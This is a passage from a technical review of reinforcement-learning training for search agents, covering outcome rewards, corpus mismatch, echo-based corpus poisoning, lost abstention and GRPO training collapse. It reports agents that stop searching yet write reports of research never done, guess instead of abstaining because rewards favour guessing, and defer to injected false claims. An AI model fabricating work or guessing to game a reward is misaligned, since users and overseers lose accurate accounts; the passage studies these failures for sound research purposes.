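The habits learned with a weaker search engine did little lasting harm. When Jin and colleagues gave the BM25 agent exact E5 at test time, its score on Bamboogle rose from 0.280 to 0.424, matching the agent trained with exact E5. With Google Search, the BM25 agent scored 0.496 and the exact-E5 agent scored 0.560, though Bamboogle has only 125 questions. The comparison did not include the agent trained on random results, so it is unclear whether that agent would have started searching again.

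This experiment varied retrieval quality under an outcome reward but kept the same corpus, so it doesn't test mismatch directly. The random engine imitates missing evidence on every question, whereas Wiki-18 lacked the evidence for 37% of the questions in Zhao and colleagues' training set. At that rate, the agents kept searching, and the missing evidence had no consistent effect on how much they searched.

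### When agents stop searching

Agents can stop searching even when the search engine works. *MultiAgent-OPD* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trained one model, Qwen3-4B, to play three roles in a team. A Leader divides the question into subtasks, Searchers look for information and write reports, and an Answerer uses the reports to answer the question. The full method trains the Searchers to imitate a teacher model that already searches well. For comparison, the paper also trained a version in which the Searchers' reward depended only on whether the final answer matched the label.

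The table follows this second version on 1,000 development questions. A workflow is one complete attempt by the team.

| Training step | Workflows that gave an answer | Workflows without a search | EM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 64.8% | 1.2% | 27.0% |
| 200 | 78.8% | 0.4% | 30.9% |
| 300 | 49.9% | 0.5% | 26.0% |
| 400 | 99.3% | 100.0% | 21.8% |
| 500 | 99.5% | 100.0% | 19.2% |

Between steps 300 and 400, the share of workflows without a search rose from 0.5% to 100%, and EM fell from 26.0% to 21.8%. The final model made no searches in 20,000 test workflows, yet 99.5% of them still contained subtasks and reports in which the Searchers wrote up research they had not done. The team averaged 17.8% on the test sets, compared with 28.6% before training and 38.7% with the full method.

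One possible reason is that workflows were more likely to produce an answer without searches. At step 300, half of them ended without an answer and scored nothing. At step 400, without searches, nearly all of them finished. The share of finished workflows with a correct answer fell from about 52% to 22%, although the ones that finished at step 300 may have had easier questions.

The training reward may also have encouraged guessing more than the tests did. During training, the Answerer gave five candidate answers per request, and the team succeeded if any of them matched the label, so guessing from memory had a better chance of success than it would with a single answer. The Leader's reward included a small bonus of at most 0.1 for search activity, but this did not keep the Searchers searching.

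Sun and colleagues ran the experiment once and caution that it does not isolate the effect of each training choice. Mismatch probably does not explain the difference between the two versions, since the full method used the same retriever and averaged 5.4 searches per workflow. The result is better evidence that a final-answer reward can fail to keep agents searching, at least in a team like this one.

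Agents trained on an outcome reward do not always skip searching. *AdaSearch* (2025) tested the released 7-billion-parameter Search-R1 model, which was also trained on an outcome reward, and found that it searched on every question, including those it could have answered from memory. The paper treats this as a fault too, because the extra searches are wasteful.

*Beyond Outcome Reward* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reports less extreme problems in two agents trained with an exact-match reward. About 23% of the smaller agent's rollouts had no search, a repeated query, or an invalid query such as a blank one. Those rollouts matched the label 20% of the time, compared with 52% for the rest. For the larger agent, the match rates were 17% and 57%.

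The faults probably explain only part of the gap, because an agent that finds nothing on a hard question is more likely to repeat itself. Also, of the rollouts that never retrieved the answer, only a third of the smaller agent's and a fifth of the larger agent's had any of the three faults. Wang and colleagues did not vary the corpus, so their results describe agents trained on outcome rewards in general.

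### Following repeated claims

A false claim can appear on many pages while the source that settles the matter appears only once. *EchoSpec* (Yang, Zeng and Li, 2026) tested how search agents handle this. The study used 1,114 questions from HotpotQA and MuSiQue for which the researchers could identify the "primary evidence", the Wiki-18 passage that states the answer. They then altered the corpus in five ways.

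| Transformation | Change to the corpus | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate | adds paraphrases of the primary evidence | original answer |
| Inject | adds paraphrases of a false claim | original answer |
| Consistent | adds the same paraphrases with the true answer inserted | original answer |
| Rewrite | edits the primary evidence to give a different answer | new answer |
| Delete | removes the primary evidence and other passages that reveal the answer | abstain |

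The paraphrases, or echoes, state an answer without supporting it. True and false echoes have the same wording apart from the answer, so an agent can't tell them apart by style.

Yang and colleagues measured how often false echoes made an agent switch to the false answer on questions it had answered correctly with the original corpus. One false echo overturned 29–48% of these correct answers in the first group of models they tested. Eight overturned 58–73% across five base models and seven agents trained by reinforcement learning, even though the primary evidence was still in the corpus. Size didn't help, as the rate was 61% for a model with 7 billion parameters and 63% for one with 32 billion. Eight true echoes were just as persuasive, raising accuracy from 17–26% to 48–57%.

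#### How stopping early contributes

Each search returns only three passages, so eight echoes can easily fill the results of the first query. Search-R1 averaged 2.49 searches per question on the original corpus and about 1.9 with eight echoes, whether the echoes were true or false. It tended to stop searching once a passage stated an answer.

Yang and colleagues then split the results for three agents by whether the agent had retrieved the primary evidence. With eight echoes in the corpus, the agents retrieved it in only 20–31% of cases. They gave the false answer 25–34% of the time when they retrieved it and 70–85% of the time when they didn't.

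These figures suggest that agents weigh evidence fairly well once they have it, but more searching only partly solves the problem. When Yang and colleagues forced Search-R1 to search at least three times and hid passages it had already seen, it retrieved the primary evidence about twice as often but still gave the false answer 55.5% of the time. The rollouts that reach the evidence without this intervention may be the ones in which the agent was already searching well.

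The choice of query also matters. One question asks who wrote the song sung by the performer of "The Story". The answer is Phil Hanseroth, but the echoes name Tim Hanseroth. Search-R1 saw the echoes, searched for "Tim Hanseroth", found that he writes songs for the performer, Brandi Carlile, and answered with his name. That search showed that the claim was plausible but did not retrieve the article that credits the song's writer.

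#### How much of this comes from training

Yang and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning makes agents defer more to echoes, but the evidence is mixed. Search-R1 switched answers 4 to 5 percentage points more often than the model it was trained from in the first tests, and 10 points more often in the main evaluation. Training on exact match raised the switching rate with eight echoes from 62.5% to 71.5% for a smaller Qwen model, but lowered it from 70.0% to 66.7% for Llama 3.1 8B. The untrained 7-billion-parameter Qwen model answered only about 200 of the 1,114 questions correctly on the original corpus, so differences of a few points could be due to chance.

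The habit was therefore mostly present before reinforcement learning, and an outcome reward did little to remove it. Corpus mismatch did not contribute to this result, because the agents trained on ordinary documents and saw the echoes only in testing. It is an open question whether training on a corpus with outdated or missing documents would make agents more or less credulous.

### The loss of abstention

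An agent abstains when it reports that it can't find the answer. Yang and colleagues measured how often agents abstain when the primary evidence is deleted and the prompt allows abstention. Before reinforcement learning, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model abstained on 47% of these questions. After 100 steps of Search-R1's training method, it abstained on only 3–14%, depending on the run.

The drop occurs because an abstention earns no more reward than a wrong answer, so the agent loses nothing by guessing. With GRPO, an abstention can never have a positive advantage, because no rollout in its group can score lower.

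The figures overstate how much good judgement the model lost. All the models tested abstained only 5 to 10 percentage points more often when the evidence was missing than when it was present, so the untrained model was also refusing many questions that it could have researched. Abstention also depends on the prompt. With its original prompt, the released Search-R1 abstained on 0.2% of the questions with deleted evidence. With a prompt that allowed it to abstain, it did so on 36.6% of them, and on 30.2% when the evidence was present.

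Other results confirm that outcome rewards discourage abstention whatever the corpus contains. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025) found that standard reinforcement training, with no document collection involved, could cut refusals of unanswerable mathematics problems by more than 80%. Making 10% of the training problems unanswerable restored much of the tendency to refuse, with little loss of accuracy on solvable problems.

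Search agents seem harder to fix this way. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained agents on Wiki-18 with a prompt that allowed them to reply "not enough information". With a plain outcome reward, the agents gave that reply on less than 2% of test questions. Adding unanswerable questions to the training data had erratic effects. When 30% of the training questions were unanswerable, an agent that started from an untrained model refused 52.2% of test questions, and its accuracy fell from 47.2% to 30.5%. An agent that was first trained on successful searches by a stronger model refused only 1.8%.

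A fixed reward for refusing was riskier still. With a reward of 0.05 for refusing, compared with 1 for a correct answer, the agent that started from an untrained model refused 99.9% of questions. The way GRPO calculates advantages probably explains this. If one of eight rollouts refuses and the other seven are wrong, the refusal gets an advantage of +2.65 however small its reward, the same as a lone correct answer would get. An untrained agent fails often enough for many groups to look like this.

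Zhang, Fan and colleagues instead set the reward for refusing separately for each question. The reward is higher if an earlier version of the agent rarely answered the question correctly, and it falls if refusals become too common during training. In the best setting, the share of the agent's answers that were correct rose from 56% to 66%, while its overall accuracy fell only from 55% to 53%.

The benefit may not carry over to other conditions. When Yang and colleagues tested the released model with a limit of four searches, it never explicitly abstained on questions whose evidence they had deleted. On one of their two test sets, about 60% of these rollouts ended with the model requesting a fifth search. The model had trained with up to 20 turns, but even when the limit was raised to eight searches, it abstained on only about 0.5% of the questions.

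Mismatch could further reduce how often agents abstain. If the corpus lacks the evidence and one rollout correctly guesses the labeled answer, GRPO makes that guess more likely and makes honest abstentions in the same group less likely. This could happen many times across the 866 questions with mixed results in Zhao and colleagues' study. Nobody appears to have compared how often agents abstain after training on Wiki-18 versus Wiki-fixed.

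### EchoSpec's training method

Yang and colleagues also used their altered corpora for training. They first had a 32-billion-parameter model answer questions by searching these corpora, with a hint that named the articles leading to the answer. They kept 3,582 rollouts that reached the correct answer through sound searches, removed the hint, and trained a 7-billion-parameter model to imitate them. Without this stage, the smaller model would rarely have searched past the echoes, and reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that sometimes occurs.

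Reinforcement learning followed, with these rewards:

| Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|
| Correct answer, primary evidence retrieved | 1 |
| Correct abstention | 1 |
| Correct answer, primary evidence not retrieved | 0.25 |
| Abstention when the corpus contains the evidence | 0 |
| Any other result, such as a wrong answer | −0.1 |

Let p be the probability that an answer is correct and λ the penalty for a wrong one. If the agent has retrieved the primary evidence, answering is better than abstaining when

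$$p - (1-p)\lambda > 0, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}.$$

When λ is 0.1, the threshold is about 9%. A correct answer without the primary evidence is worth only 0.25, which raises the threshold to about 29%. An additional bonus for retrieving the evidence doesn't affect the choice between answering and abstaining.

GRPO usually divides by the standard deviation, which would cancel λ in groups that contain only wrong answers and abstentions. When Yang and colleagues kept this division, agents abstained on 61–79% of answerable questions within 50 steps, so they only subtracted the group average.

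The next table compares versions of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The first three result columns are for a corpus with eight false echoes. Precision is the share of answers given that were correct, averaged over seven ordinary question sets.

| Training | Correct answers overturned | Primary evidence retrieved | EM | Abstention when evidence is deleted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
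| None | 58.8% | 7.1% | 5.5% | 49.2% | 41.1% |
| Exact match | 67.7% | 15.9% | 8.1% | 1.4% | 37.2% |
| New reward, no imitation | 69.4% | 9.4% | 5.2% | 32.5% | 42.4% |
| Imitation only | 47.2% | 21.0% | 13.9% | 33.1% | 47.0% |
| Full EchoSpec | 28.9% | 25.8% | 16.7% | 37.6% | 47.1% |

The new reward alone restored much of the abstention but did not make the agent resist echoes. The agent first had to learn to keep searching after finding them. Replacing the 32-billion-parameter model with the 7-billion-parameter one in the imitation stage left the overturned share at 51.5%. Much of the improvement therefore depends on having a stronger model to imitate.

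The restored abstention was still not very selective. The fully trained Qwen agent abstained on 37.6% of questions when the evidence was missing and on 27.8% when it was present. Llama 3.1 8B learned the distinction better, abstaining on 52.5% and 25.0%, respectively. The Qwen agent also answered fewer ordinary questions correctly than Search-R1, which almost never abstains (34.9% compared with 38.4%).

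The agent's resistance to echoes carried over to two search engines it had not trained with, but less well to echoes written in a different style. False echoes overturned 19.0% of correct answers when they were written by the model that had produced the training echoes, and 38.8% when they were written by another model, Phi-4.

The Delete transformation deliberately creates gaps like those in Wiki-18, but it also changes the label to match, so an agent that finds nothing and says so scores 1. Researchers could likewise relabel the 3,321 questions that Zhao and colleagues identified, after checking that no other passage gives the answer. Agents would then earn reward on those questions for honestly reporting failure instead of for guessing luckily.

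## Does mismatch cause training to collapse?

Wrong rewards can lower an agent's accuracy without stopping it from learning. Training collapse is a more severe failure, in which the reward falls and does not recover, often because the model has started to write nonsense. *Negative Advantage Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) defines a run as collapsed if its average reward comes within 2% of its peak and later stays below 80% of that peak for five consecutive steps. A step is one batch of questions and the updates based on it. For example, if the reward peaks at 0.50, five steps in a row below 0.40 count as a collapse.

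Zhang and colleagues blame mismatch for the collapse of Search-R1. Their argument has four premises:

1. Many of the rewards in Search-R1's training are wrong, because questions, documents and labels disagree.
2. Wrong rewards push the model in the wrong direction, by penalising sound research and rewarding false answers that happen to match the label.
3. These pushes build up until the model collapses.
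4. Accurate rewards prevent the collapse.

They conclude that accurate rewards are "a necessary condition" for training search agents stably.

The first premise is plausible, even if the audit's figure of 20.64% is uncertain. The second is true of some questions, mainly those on which the agent can guess a wrong label. For the third and fourth, Zhang and colleagues compare two training curves. Their conclusion that accurate rewards are necessary for stability also goes further than the premises. If accurate rewards prevent collapse, they are sufficient for stability, but they are necessary only if nothing else can stabilise training on inaccurate rewards.

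### SearchGym's comparison of two training curves

One curve shows Search-R1's average reward, which fluctuates and then collapses after about 160 steps. The other shows the first stage of SearchGym's training, where the reward rises steadily. Zhang and colleagues took the Search-R1 curve from that project's public training log rather than training the agent themselves. They do not say in their text which logged run they used or whether it was trained with PPO or GRPO. The algorithm matters because Jin and colleagues had already reported that GRPO collapsed in long runs while PPO stayed stable on the same questions, labels and corpus.

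The two runs differed in much more than the accuracy of their rewards. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2025) closely followed Search-R1's GRPO setup and lists its settings, though the logged run may have used slightly different ones. The table below compares the listed settings with SearchGym's.

| | Search-R1 with GRPO | SearchGym, first stage |
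|---|---|---|
| Questions | Natural Questions and HotpotQA | synthetic chains of 1 to 6 facts |
| Corpus | 21 million passages | about 3,600 documents |
| Results per search | 3 passages | 5 results, which the agent can open |
| Turn limit | 4 | 16 |
| Reward | exact match | token F1 |
| Rollouts per question | 5 | 8 |
| Questions per step | 512 | 128 |
| Learning rate | 0.000001 | 0.000005 |
| Clipping limit ε | 0.2 | 0.4 |
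| Penalty for drifting from the reference model | 0.001 | none |

SearchGym's reward kept rising despite a learning rate five times as high, looser clipping and no drift penalty, all of which would normally make training less stable. But its task was also easier, because the agent searched a tiny corpus, started with the simplest type of question and earned partial credit for partly correct answers. The steady rise could therefore reflect easy questions as much as accurate labels.

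The step numbers are not comparable either, because with these settings Search-R1 processes 2,560 rollouts per step and SearchGym processes 1,024. SearchGym therefore takes 400 steps to process as many rollouts as Search-R1 does in 160.

After the synthetic stages, Zhang and colleagues also trained their own agents for 200 steps on questions from public benchmarks, with the local Wikipedia as the corpus, to get them used to real documents. They mention no collapse in this phase, but it was short and began with a capable agent, so it is only weak evidence that such data can be harmless.

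### How good searches lose probability

Deng and colleagues trace the collapse to a side effect of GRPO that they call lazy likelihood displacement. The probability of correct rollouts stays the same or falls after an update that should raise it.

One of their examples is the question "Who won the NRL grand final in 2015?", about Australian rugby league. Two rollouts sent almost the same query and retrieved passages from the same article, but one answered "North Queensland Cowboys" and scored 1, while the other answered "North Queensland" and scored 0. Because all tokens in a rollout share one advantage, the update encouraged the query in the first rollout and discouraged nearly the same query in the second.

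Suppose all five rollouts in a group begin with the same good query and four of them answer correctly. Each success has an advantage of +0.5 and the failure has −2, so the advantages applied to the query add up to zero, and the model gets no net reinforcement for repeating it.

The balance can also tip below zero, because an update to one token affects similar tokens elsewhere. In Deng and colleagues' analysis, the effect of one token's update on another is proportional to

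$$\alpha\,\langle h, h'\rangle,$$

where h and h′ are the model's internal representations of the text before each token. Their inner product is large when the two contexts are alike. The factor α compares the model's prediction errors at the two positions. If both tokens are the same word, and the model gave it probability p each time, α is roughly (1 − p)². This is 0.01 when p is 0.9 and 0.25 when p is 0.5, so a less confident model suffers 25 times as much interference.

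Lower confidence also strengthens the upward pushes from correct rollouts. However, Deng and colleagues found that after about step 80, incorrect rollouts were consistently less probable than correct ones, which gives the downward pushes from incorrect rollouts extra weight. The model then becomes less confident, which increases the interference and lowers its confidence further, in a cycle they call a death spiral.

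Training on Natural Questions collapsed in three phases. At first, the reward rose while the probability of correct rollouts barely changed. Between about steps 60 and 120, that probability fell slowly while the reward kept rising. After step 120, the probability dropped sharply, the updates became very large, and the reward collapsed. The number of searches and the length of the rollouts stayed nearly constant before the collapse, so longer rollouts do not explain it.

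Two further measurements support the account. By step 140, about 60% of incorrect rollouts began with a search that retrieved the same documents as a correct rollout's search. Deng and colleagues also applied single GRPO updates to the model at different points in training, resetting it after each question. Around steps 120 to 140, a single update made the correct rollouts less probable for more than half of the questions tested.

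Search makes the problem worse because retrieved passages differ from the text the model would write itself. As more passages were added to its context, the model assigned lower probability to its own next words.

#### A penalty for losing probability

Deng and colleagues' remedy, LLDS, penalises such losses directly. For each token k in an action, such as a query with the reasoning before it, let

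$$\Delta_k = \ln \pi_{\text{old}}(k) - \ln \pi(k),$$

where π_old is the probability before the update and π the probability after it. If the Δ values for an action add up to more than zero, the action has become less probable, and LLDS adds the positive ones to the loss. It does this only in rollouts whose advantage is zero or positive. A weight λ sets the strength of the penalty.

All four Qwen2.5 models that Deng and colleagues tested collapsed within 300 steps without the penalty, and none collapsed with it. The effect depended on the penalty's strength in one of the smaller models, where plain GRPO collapsed around step 200, a weak penalty (λ = 0.01) delayed collapse to about step 220, and a stronger one (λ = 0.2) kept training stable beyond step 500. With the penalty, the 7-billion-parameter base model's average exact match rose to 0.480, compared with 0.350 for the best Search-R1 checkpoint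 from before the collapse.

LLDS uses the same rewards as plain GRPO, so its penalty protects a guess that matches a wrong label just as it protects a well-researched answer. The success of LLDS fits Deng and colleagues' explanation but does not rule out others, because any method that slows harmful changes in probability might delay a collapse, whatever started it.

### When penalties outweigh rewards

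Wu and colleagues also emphasise good searches in failed rollouts, but they attribute the collapse to a lasting excess of negative advantages. A penalty makes the model less likely to repeat what it wrote, but doesn't specify what to write instead. If the answer was coherent but wrong, the penalty can also make the model less likely to write coherently. Positive advantages would counteract this, but Wu and colleagues found them too weak through almost all of training.

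Negative advantages can dominate even though the advantages in a GRPO group sum to zero, because they sum to zero over rollouts but not necessarily over tokens. Suppose one rollout in five succeeds, with an advantage of +2, and the others have −0.5 each. If the successful rollout has 100 tokens and each failure has 200, the token advantages add up to +200 and −400. Some versions of GRPO, including Deng and colleagues', average over all the tokens in a group, so longer failures carry more weight. Wu and colleagues do not say how much of the imbalance this explains.

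In these runs, the model first produced mixtures of letters and stray symbols, and later repeated single words or symbols, especially the marker that opens its reasoning. The randomness of its output rose during the first stage and fell during the second, so the fall did not mean the model was recovering.

#### How many penalised searches were good?

Wu and colleagues looked for good searches in failed rollouts by comparing each search with the successful rollouts for the same question. They scored each search by c, the share of its retrieved documents that also appeared in a successful rollout. For Qwen2.5-7B, 43.97% of the penalised intermediate steps retrieved only documents that also appeared in a successful rollout (c = 1).

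A step with a score of 1 is probably useful, but not certainly. Wu and colleagues judged 89% of a sample of 100 such steps to be helpful. A language model judged 83% of steps with a score of 1 to be helpful, and 17% of those with a score of 0. If the 83% and 89% rates also apply to the penalised steps, about 36% to 39% of all penalised steps were helpful searches that scored 1.

The figure mainly measures how poorly a single score for the whole rollout reflects the quality of each step, a problem that would remain even with perfect labels and a complete corpus. It does not estimate how many rewards were wrong, because an agent can find the right article, misread it and deserve its score of 0.

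Wu and colleagues' method, CalibAdv, makes three changes:

- It multiplies the negative advantage of each search by 1 − c. If two of three retrieved documents also appeared in a successful rollout, an advantage of −0.5 shrinks to −0.17. Repeated searches do not get this reduction.
- At the final answer, it scales up the positive advantages until their total equals that of the negative ones.
- It puts the marker that opens the reasoning into the prompt, so that the model no longer has to write it and training no longer changes its probability.

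The third change, a small one, was to put this marker in the prompt, and it was enough to get Qwen2.5-7B through the whole run without collapsing. Before that, every rollout had to produce the marker, so successes pushed its probability up and failures pushed it down. Nearly all the tokens affected by GRPO's clipping were pieces of the marker. After the change, about 7% of test outputs were still close to nonsense. Adding the softer penalties for searches raised the average F1 from 52.6 to 56.3, and rebalancing the final answers removed the remaining nonsense.

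### Drift away from successful actions

*Improving Search Agent with One Line of Code* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) focuses on ρ, the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one, which GRPO clips. In their GRPO run, ρ stayed near 1 at first but later fell sharply towards 0, and the reward fell with it.

A low ρ is a particular problem for tokens in successful rollouts, which training should make more probable. The strength of GRPO's push on such a token is

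$$\hat{A}\,\rho.$$

With an advantage of +2, the push is 2 when ρ is 1, but only 0.02 when ρ is 0.01. The push is therefore weakest for the successful actions whose probability has fallen most. Clipping doesn't help, because when the advantage is positive it only limits increases in probability.

Li and colleagues' method, SAPO, adds γ log ρ to the objective for any token with a positive advantage and a ρ below a threshold. They set γ to 0.1 and the threshold to 1. Except at the threshold, the extra term adds a constant push of 0.1, so the token in the example gets 0.12 instead of 0.02.

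Li and colleagues compared SAPO with plain GRPO in 300-step runs on Natural Questions and HotpotQA, with Wiki-18 as the corpus and token F1 as the reward. Average exact match was 0.388 with GRPO and 0.429 with SAPO. Applying SAPO's extra term to all tokens gave only 0.398, so restricting it to successful actions seems to matter. Their headline gain of 10.6 points is larger because they used Search-R1's published score as the baseline rather than their own GRPO run.

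A fall in ρ is probably a late symptom of collapse rather than its original cause. Deng and colleagues split each batch of 512 questions into two updates. During the first, the current model is the one that produced the rollouts, so ρ should be 1. ρ can fall near 0 in the second only if the first update changed the model enormously, or if the program that generates the text and the program that updates the model assign the text different probabilities. Deng and colleagues mention this discrepancy between programs as another proposed cause of collapse.

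Zhao and colleagues provide some evidence that outdated rollouts harm training. They kept each update at 16 questions but increased the batch from 32 questions to 512, so the last updates in each batch used rollouts from a much older version of the model. Qwen3-8B generally became less accurate as the batch grew, most steeply with Search-R1 and IGPO. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct showed no consistent decline. The corpus was the same for every batch size, so missing documents cannot explain Qwen3-8B's decline.

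### When an agent stops answering

Deng, Wu and Li's accounts all concern GRPO, but training with PPO can collapse too. In *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained agents with PPO and token F1 and found that the score sometimes dropped sharply. The agents gave fewer answers, though the ones they gave were about as accurate as before. Xu and colleagues call this answer avoidance. It differs from the collapse in Sun and colleagues' team of agents, which stopped searching but kept answering.

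Xu and colleagues say the agent stops answering because a missing answer scores 0, the same as a wrong one, so it can avoid the effort of reasoning without a penalty. This explanation is incomplete because any answer has some chance of a reward and a missing answer has none, so answering still has a higher expected reward. Exact match also gives 0 for a missing answer, but training with exact match stayed stable under otherwise similar conditions. The equal scores therefore don't explain why the agent stops answering, though they may explain why it doesn't quickly start again.

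Xu and colleagues stabilized training by subtracting 0.1 from the reward if the agent did not search and another 0.1 if it did not answer. These penalties didn't correct any labels or add any documents, but the average exact match of the 7-billion-parameter agent rose from 0.391 to 0.429, slightly above the 0.422 it reached when trained with exact match as the reward.

The prompt also affected whether training collapsed. With PPO and exact match, agents collapsed when the prompt required them to reason before every action. They produced more and more reasoning markers, and eventually empty or pointless ones. In the ten steps before the collapse, the number of markers correlated with the reward at 0.43, compared with −0.05 in a stable run. Agents whose prompt asked only for searches and an answer trained stably.

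### Stable and unstable training on the same data

If mismatch were enough to cause collapse, every method trained on the same mismatched data should eventually collapse. Wu and colleagues' main experiment comes close to testing this. They trained all methods on the same questions from HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA, using the same retrieval system, with Wiki-18 as the corpus and token F1 as the reward. The data contained mismatch because 2WikiMultihopQA is newer than Wiki-18 and relies on documents that the corpus lacks.

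The next table gives the step at which each run collapsed. "LLD" is Wu and colleagues' name for Deng and colleagues' penalty. The SimpleTIR method discards rollouts containing a turn with neither a search nor an answer.

| Model | Plain GRPO | SimpleTIR | LLD | CalibAdv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B (205 steps) | 58 | 65 | no collapse | no collapse |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct (205 steps) | 40 | 54 | no collapse | no collapse |
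| Qwen2.5-3B (410 steps) | 292 | 310 | no usable model | no collapse |

For Qwen2.5-7B, plain GRPO collapsed at step 58, while LLD and CalibAdv completed all 205 steps. CalibAdv finished with an average F1 of 56.7, compared with 49.2 for the last GRPO checkpoint saved before the collapse. All three methods used the same questions, labels and documents, but they differed in how they turned rewards into updates.

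Two other methods, GiGPO and MT-GRPO, also avoided collapse on Qwen2.5-7B. They are less useful for comparison because their agents made only one search per question, or slightly more, so the problems of repeated searching had little chance to arise. Tree-GRPO collapsed at step 147.

The timing also gives reason to doubt that label errors build up. A full pass through the training data took 205 steps, so by step 58 the agent had seen about 28% of the questions, each only once. Search-R1's collapse in the SearchGym comparison probably also came during the first pass, because 160 steps of 512 questions cover less than half of the 169,615 questions that Li and colleagues count in its training data. Repeated exposure to the same wrong label therefore can't have caused the first collapse and probably didn't cause Search-R1's. Errors could still have built up through a habit that many questions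 reward, such as guessing.

Xu and colleagues' experiments support the same conclusion. The experiments all used Natural Questions and HotpotQA with Wiki-18, and varied one part of the training setup at a time.

| Reasoning required by the prompt? | Reward | Algorithm | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | exact match | PPO | collapse |
| no | exact match | PPO | stable |
| no | token F1 | PPO | collapse |
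| no | token F1 with penalties for skipping actions | PPO | stable |
| no | exact match | GRPO | frequent collapse |
| no | exact match | REINFORCE | stable |

REINFORCE is an older algorithm, and this version uses each rollout's reward directly, without PPO's critic or GRPO's comparison with a group. With the 7-billion-parameter model, it had the highest average exact match of the three algorithms, at 0.437.

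PPO is therefore more stable than GRPO in most, but not all, of these comparisons. Xu and colleagues' PPO run with required reasoning resembles the original Search-R1 setup, in which Jin and colleagues found PPO stable. Xu and colleagues could not fully reproduce Search-R1's published scores, so some unreported detail may matter.

These results show that training can be stable without accurate rewards, at least for a few hundred steps. The stable runs used the same kind of mismatched data that Zhang and colleagues blame for the collapse. Mismatch on this scale is not enough to cause a collapse, since changing the algorithm, the prompt or the reward rule prevented one. Longer runs might still collapse. Deng and colleagues trained for more than 500 steps, but Wu and colleagues made only one or two passes through the training data.

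### Can training collapse when the rewards are accurate?

Accurate rewards aren't necessary for stability, but they might be sufficient. SearchGym's rising curve is consistent with this, but Zhang and colleagues' other results suggest that accuracy alone is not enough. They compared their two-stage curriculum with training on a mixture of easy and hard questions from the start, using the same verified synthetic data for both. The curriculum averaged 52.1% and the mixed version 47.0%, and they conclude that a gradual increase in difficulty is essential for stable training. However, the mixed version's lower score does not show that its training collapsed, and they do not report that it did.

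Collapse also occurs in tasks without a document collection. *SimpleTIR* (2025), which Deng and colleagues cite as another example of GRPO collapsing, trained models to solve mathematics problems by running code. Missing documents can't be the cause there, although some labels may be wrong. Wu and colleagues cite *RAGEN* (2025) for the view that sparse rewards in tasks with several turns cause the trouble. A model that takes many actions before receiving one score gets little information about which of them helped, even when the score is correct.

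Zhao and colleagues found that collapse can depend on how often training repeats the same questions. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for about 700 steps, using five passes through 9,000 questions, three passes through 15,000, or one pass through 45,000. With 9,000 or 15,000 questions, at least one of the four training methods collapsed in the second half of the run. With 45,000, the curves for Search-R1 and GiGPO were smoother. The best checkpoints were about equally accurate in all three cases and often came well before the end of training.

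The paper's main text does not specify which corpus these runs used. Wiki-fixed seems more likely, because the paper's comparisons of reward methods and search limits both include Search-R1's score of 49.49 with Wiki-fixed. If so, training collapsed even though the corpus contained the annotated evidence for every question. Wrong or ambiguous labels could still have contributed, and repetition would give the model more chances to learn them. But repetition also encourages a model to memorise correct answers and to write more uniformly, so the collapse is not evidence of label errors in particular.

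These examples make it doubtful that accurate rewards guarantee stability. They don't disprove it, because none of them combines fully verified rewards with a clear collapse in a search task.

### How wrong rewards could still contribute

LLDS and CalibAdv may prevent collapse by stopping wrong rewards from causing harm, so they could succeed even if mismatch had made the original runs less stable. The accounts of Deng and Wu suggest how this might happen.

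When the evidence for a question is missing from the corpus, four of five rollouts might send the same sensible query, find nothing and answer wrongly, while the fifth guesses the label without searching. The guess gets an advantage of +2 and the other four rollouts get −0.5 each, so the total push on the query is −2. The total was zero in the earlier example, where all five rollouts sent the same query and four answered correctly. An unsupported match therefore makes the displacement worse, because no successful rollout contains the query and pushes its probability back up.

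CalibAdv's softer penalties would not protect the query in this case, because they apply only to searches that retrieve the same documents as a successful rollout, and here the successful rollout retrieved none. CalibAdv's corrections also depend on the same labels as the rewards.

String matching also penalizes rollouts unfairly. The rollout that answered "North Queensland" had found the right team but received no reward because its answer was missing a word. This is a scoring fault rather than a mismatch, but it has the same effect on the update. Token F1 would have given that answer 0.8, although GRPO can turn even a small difference in reward into a large negative advantage.

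GRPO partly protects against other label errors. If every rollout gives the same correct answer but the label is wrong, all the rewards are 0, so every advantage is also 0. PPO lacks this protection, because if its critic predicts a reward above 0, all those correct rollouts get a negative advantage. If undeserved penalties were the main cause of collapse, PPO should therefore be at least as vulnerable as GRPO. With exact-match rewards, PPO has usually been more stable, which suggests that wrong labels are at most a secondary cause of GRPO's collapses.

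Zhao and colleagues also reported no collapse from missing documents in their main comparison. About 10% of their training questions produced mixed results even though Wiki-18 lacked the evidence, yet all four methods gave usable agents after one pass. This is weak evidence that mismatch doesn't cause collapse, because they had chosen learning rates that avoided it. At a higher learning rate, the same questions might have destabilized a run that would otherwise have been stable.

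### Testing the effect of mismatch alone

None of the experiments discussed here measures the time to collapse while changing only label accuracy or corpus completeness. Such a test would start with plain GRPO, since a method that never collapses can't show whether mismatch makes collapse happen sooner. Every run would use the same model, questions, prompt, reward rule, learning rate and software.

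SearchGym's synthetic world would be an easy place to start, because its builders know the correct answer to every question. Researchers could train one group of agents on the correct labels and others with 10%, 20% or 40% of the labels replaced by plausible wrong answers. In separate runs, they could keep the correct labels but delete the supporting documents for the same shares of questions. Training on the unaltered data with Search-R1's settings would test whether accurate rewards are enough to prevent the collapse.

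A second version could use real questions and Wiki-fixed. After people had checked the labels, researchers could remove from Wiki-fixed the documents that Wiki-18 lacks and change nothing else. Each condition would need several seeds, because the step at which a run collapses may vary widely by chance. Researchers should record both the reward and the probability of correct rollouts, which Deng and colleagues saw fall long before the reward did.

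If Zhang and colleagues are right, the clean runs should stay stable and the corrupted ones should collapse. If GRPO itself is the cause, all of them should collapse at about the same step. If mismatch is a contributing cause, the clean runs may collapse too, but the corrupted ones should collapse earlier, and those with the largest share of errors should collapse first.

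## Building a synthetic corpus in which every question can be answered

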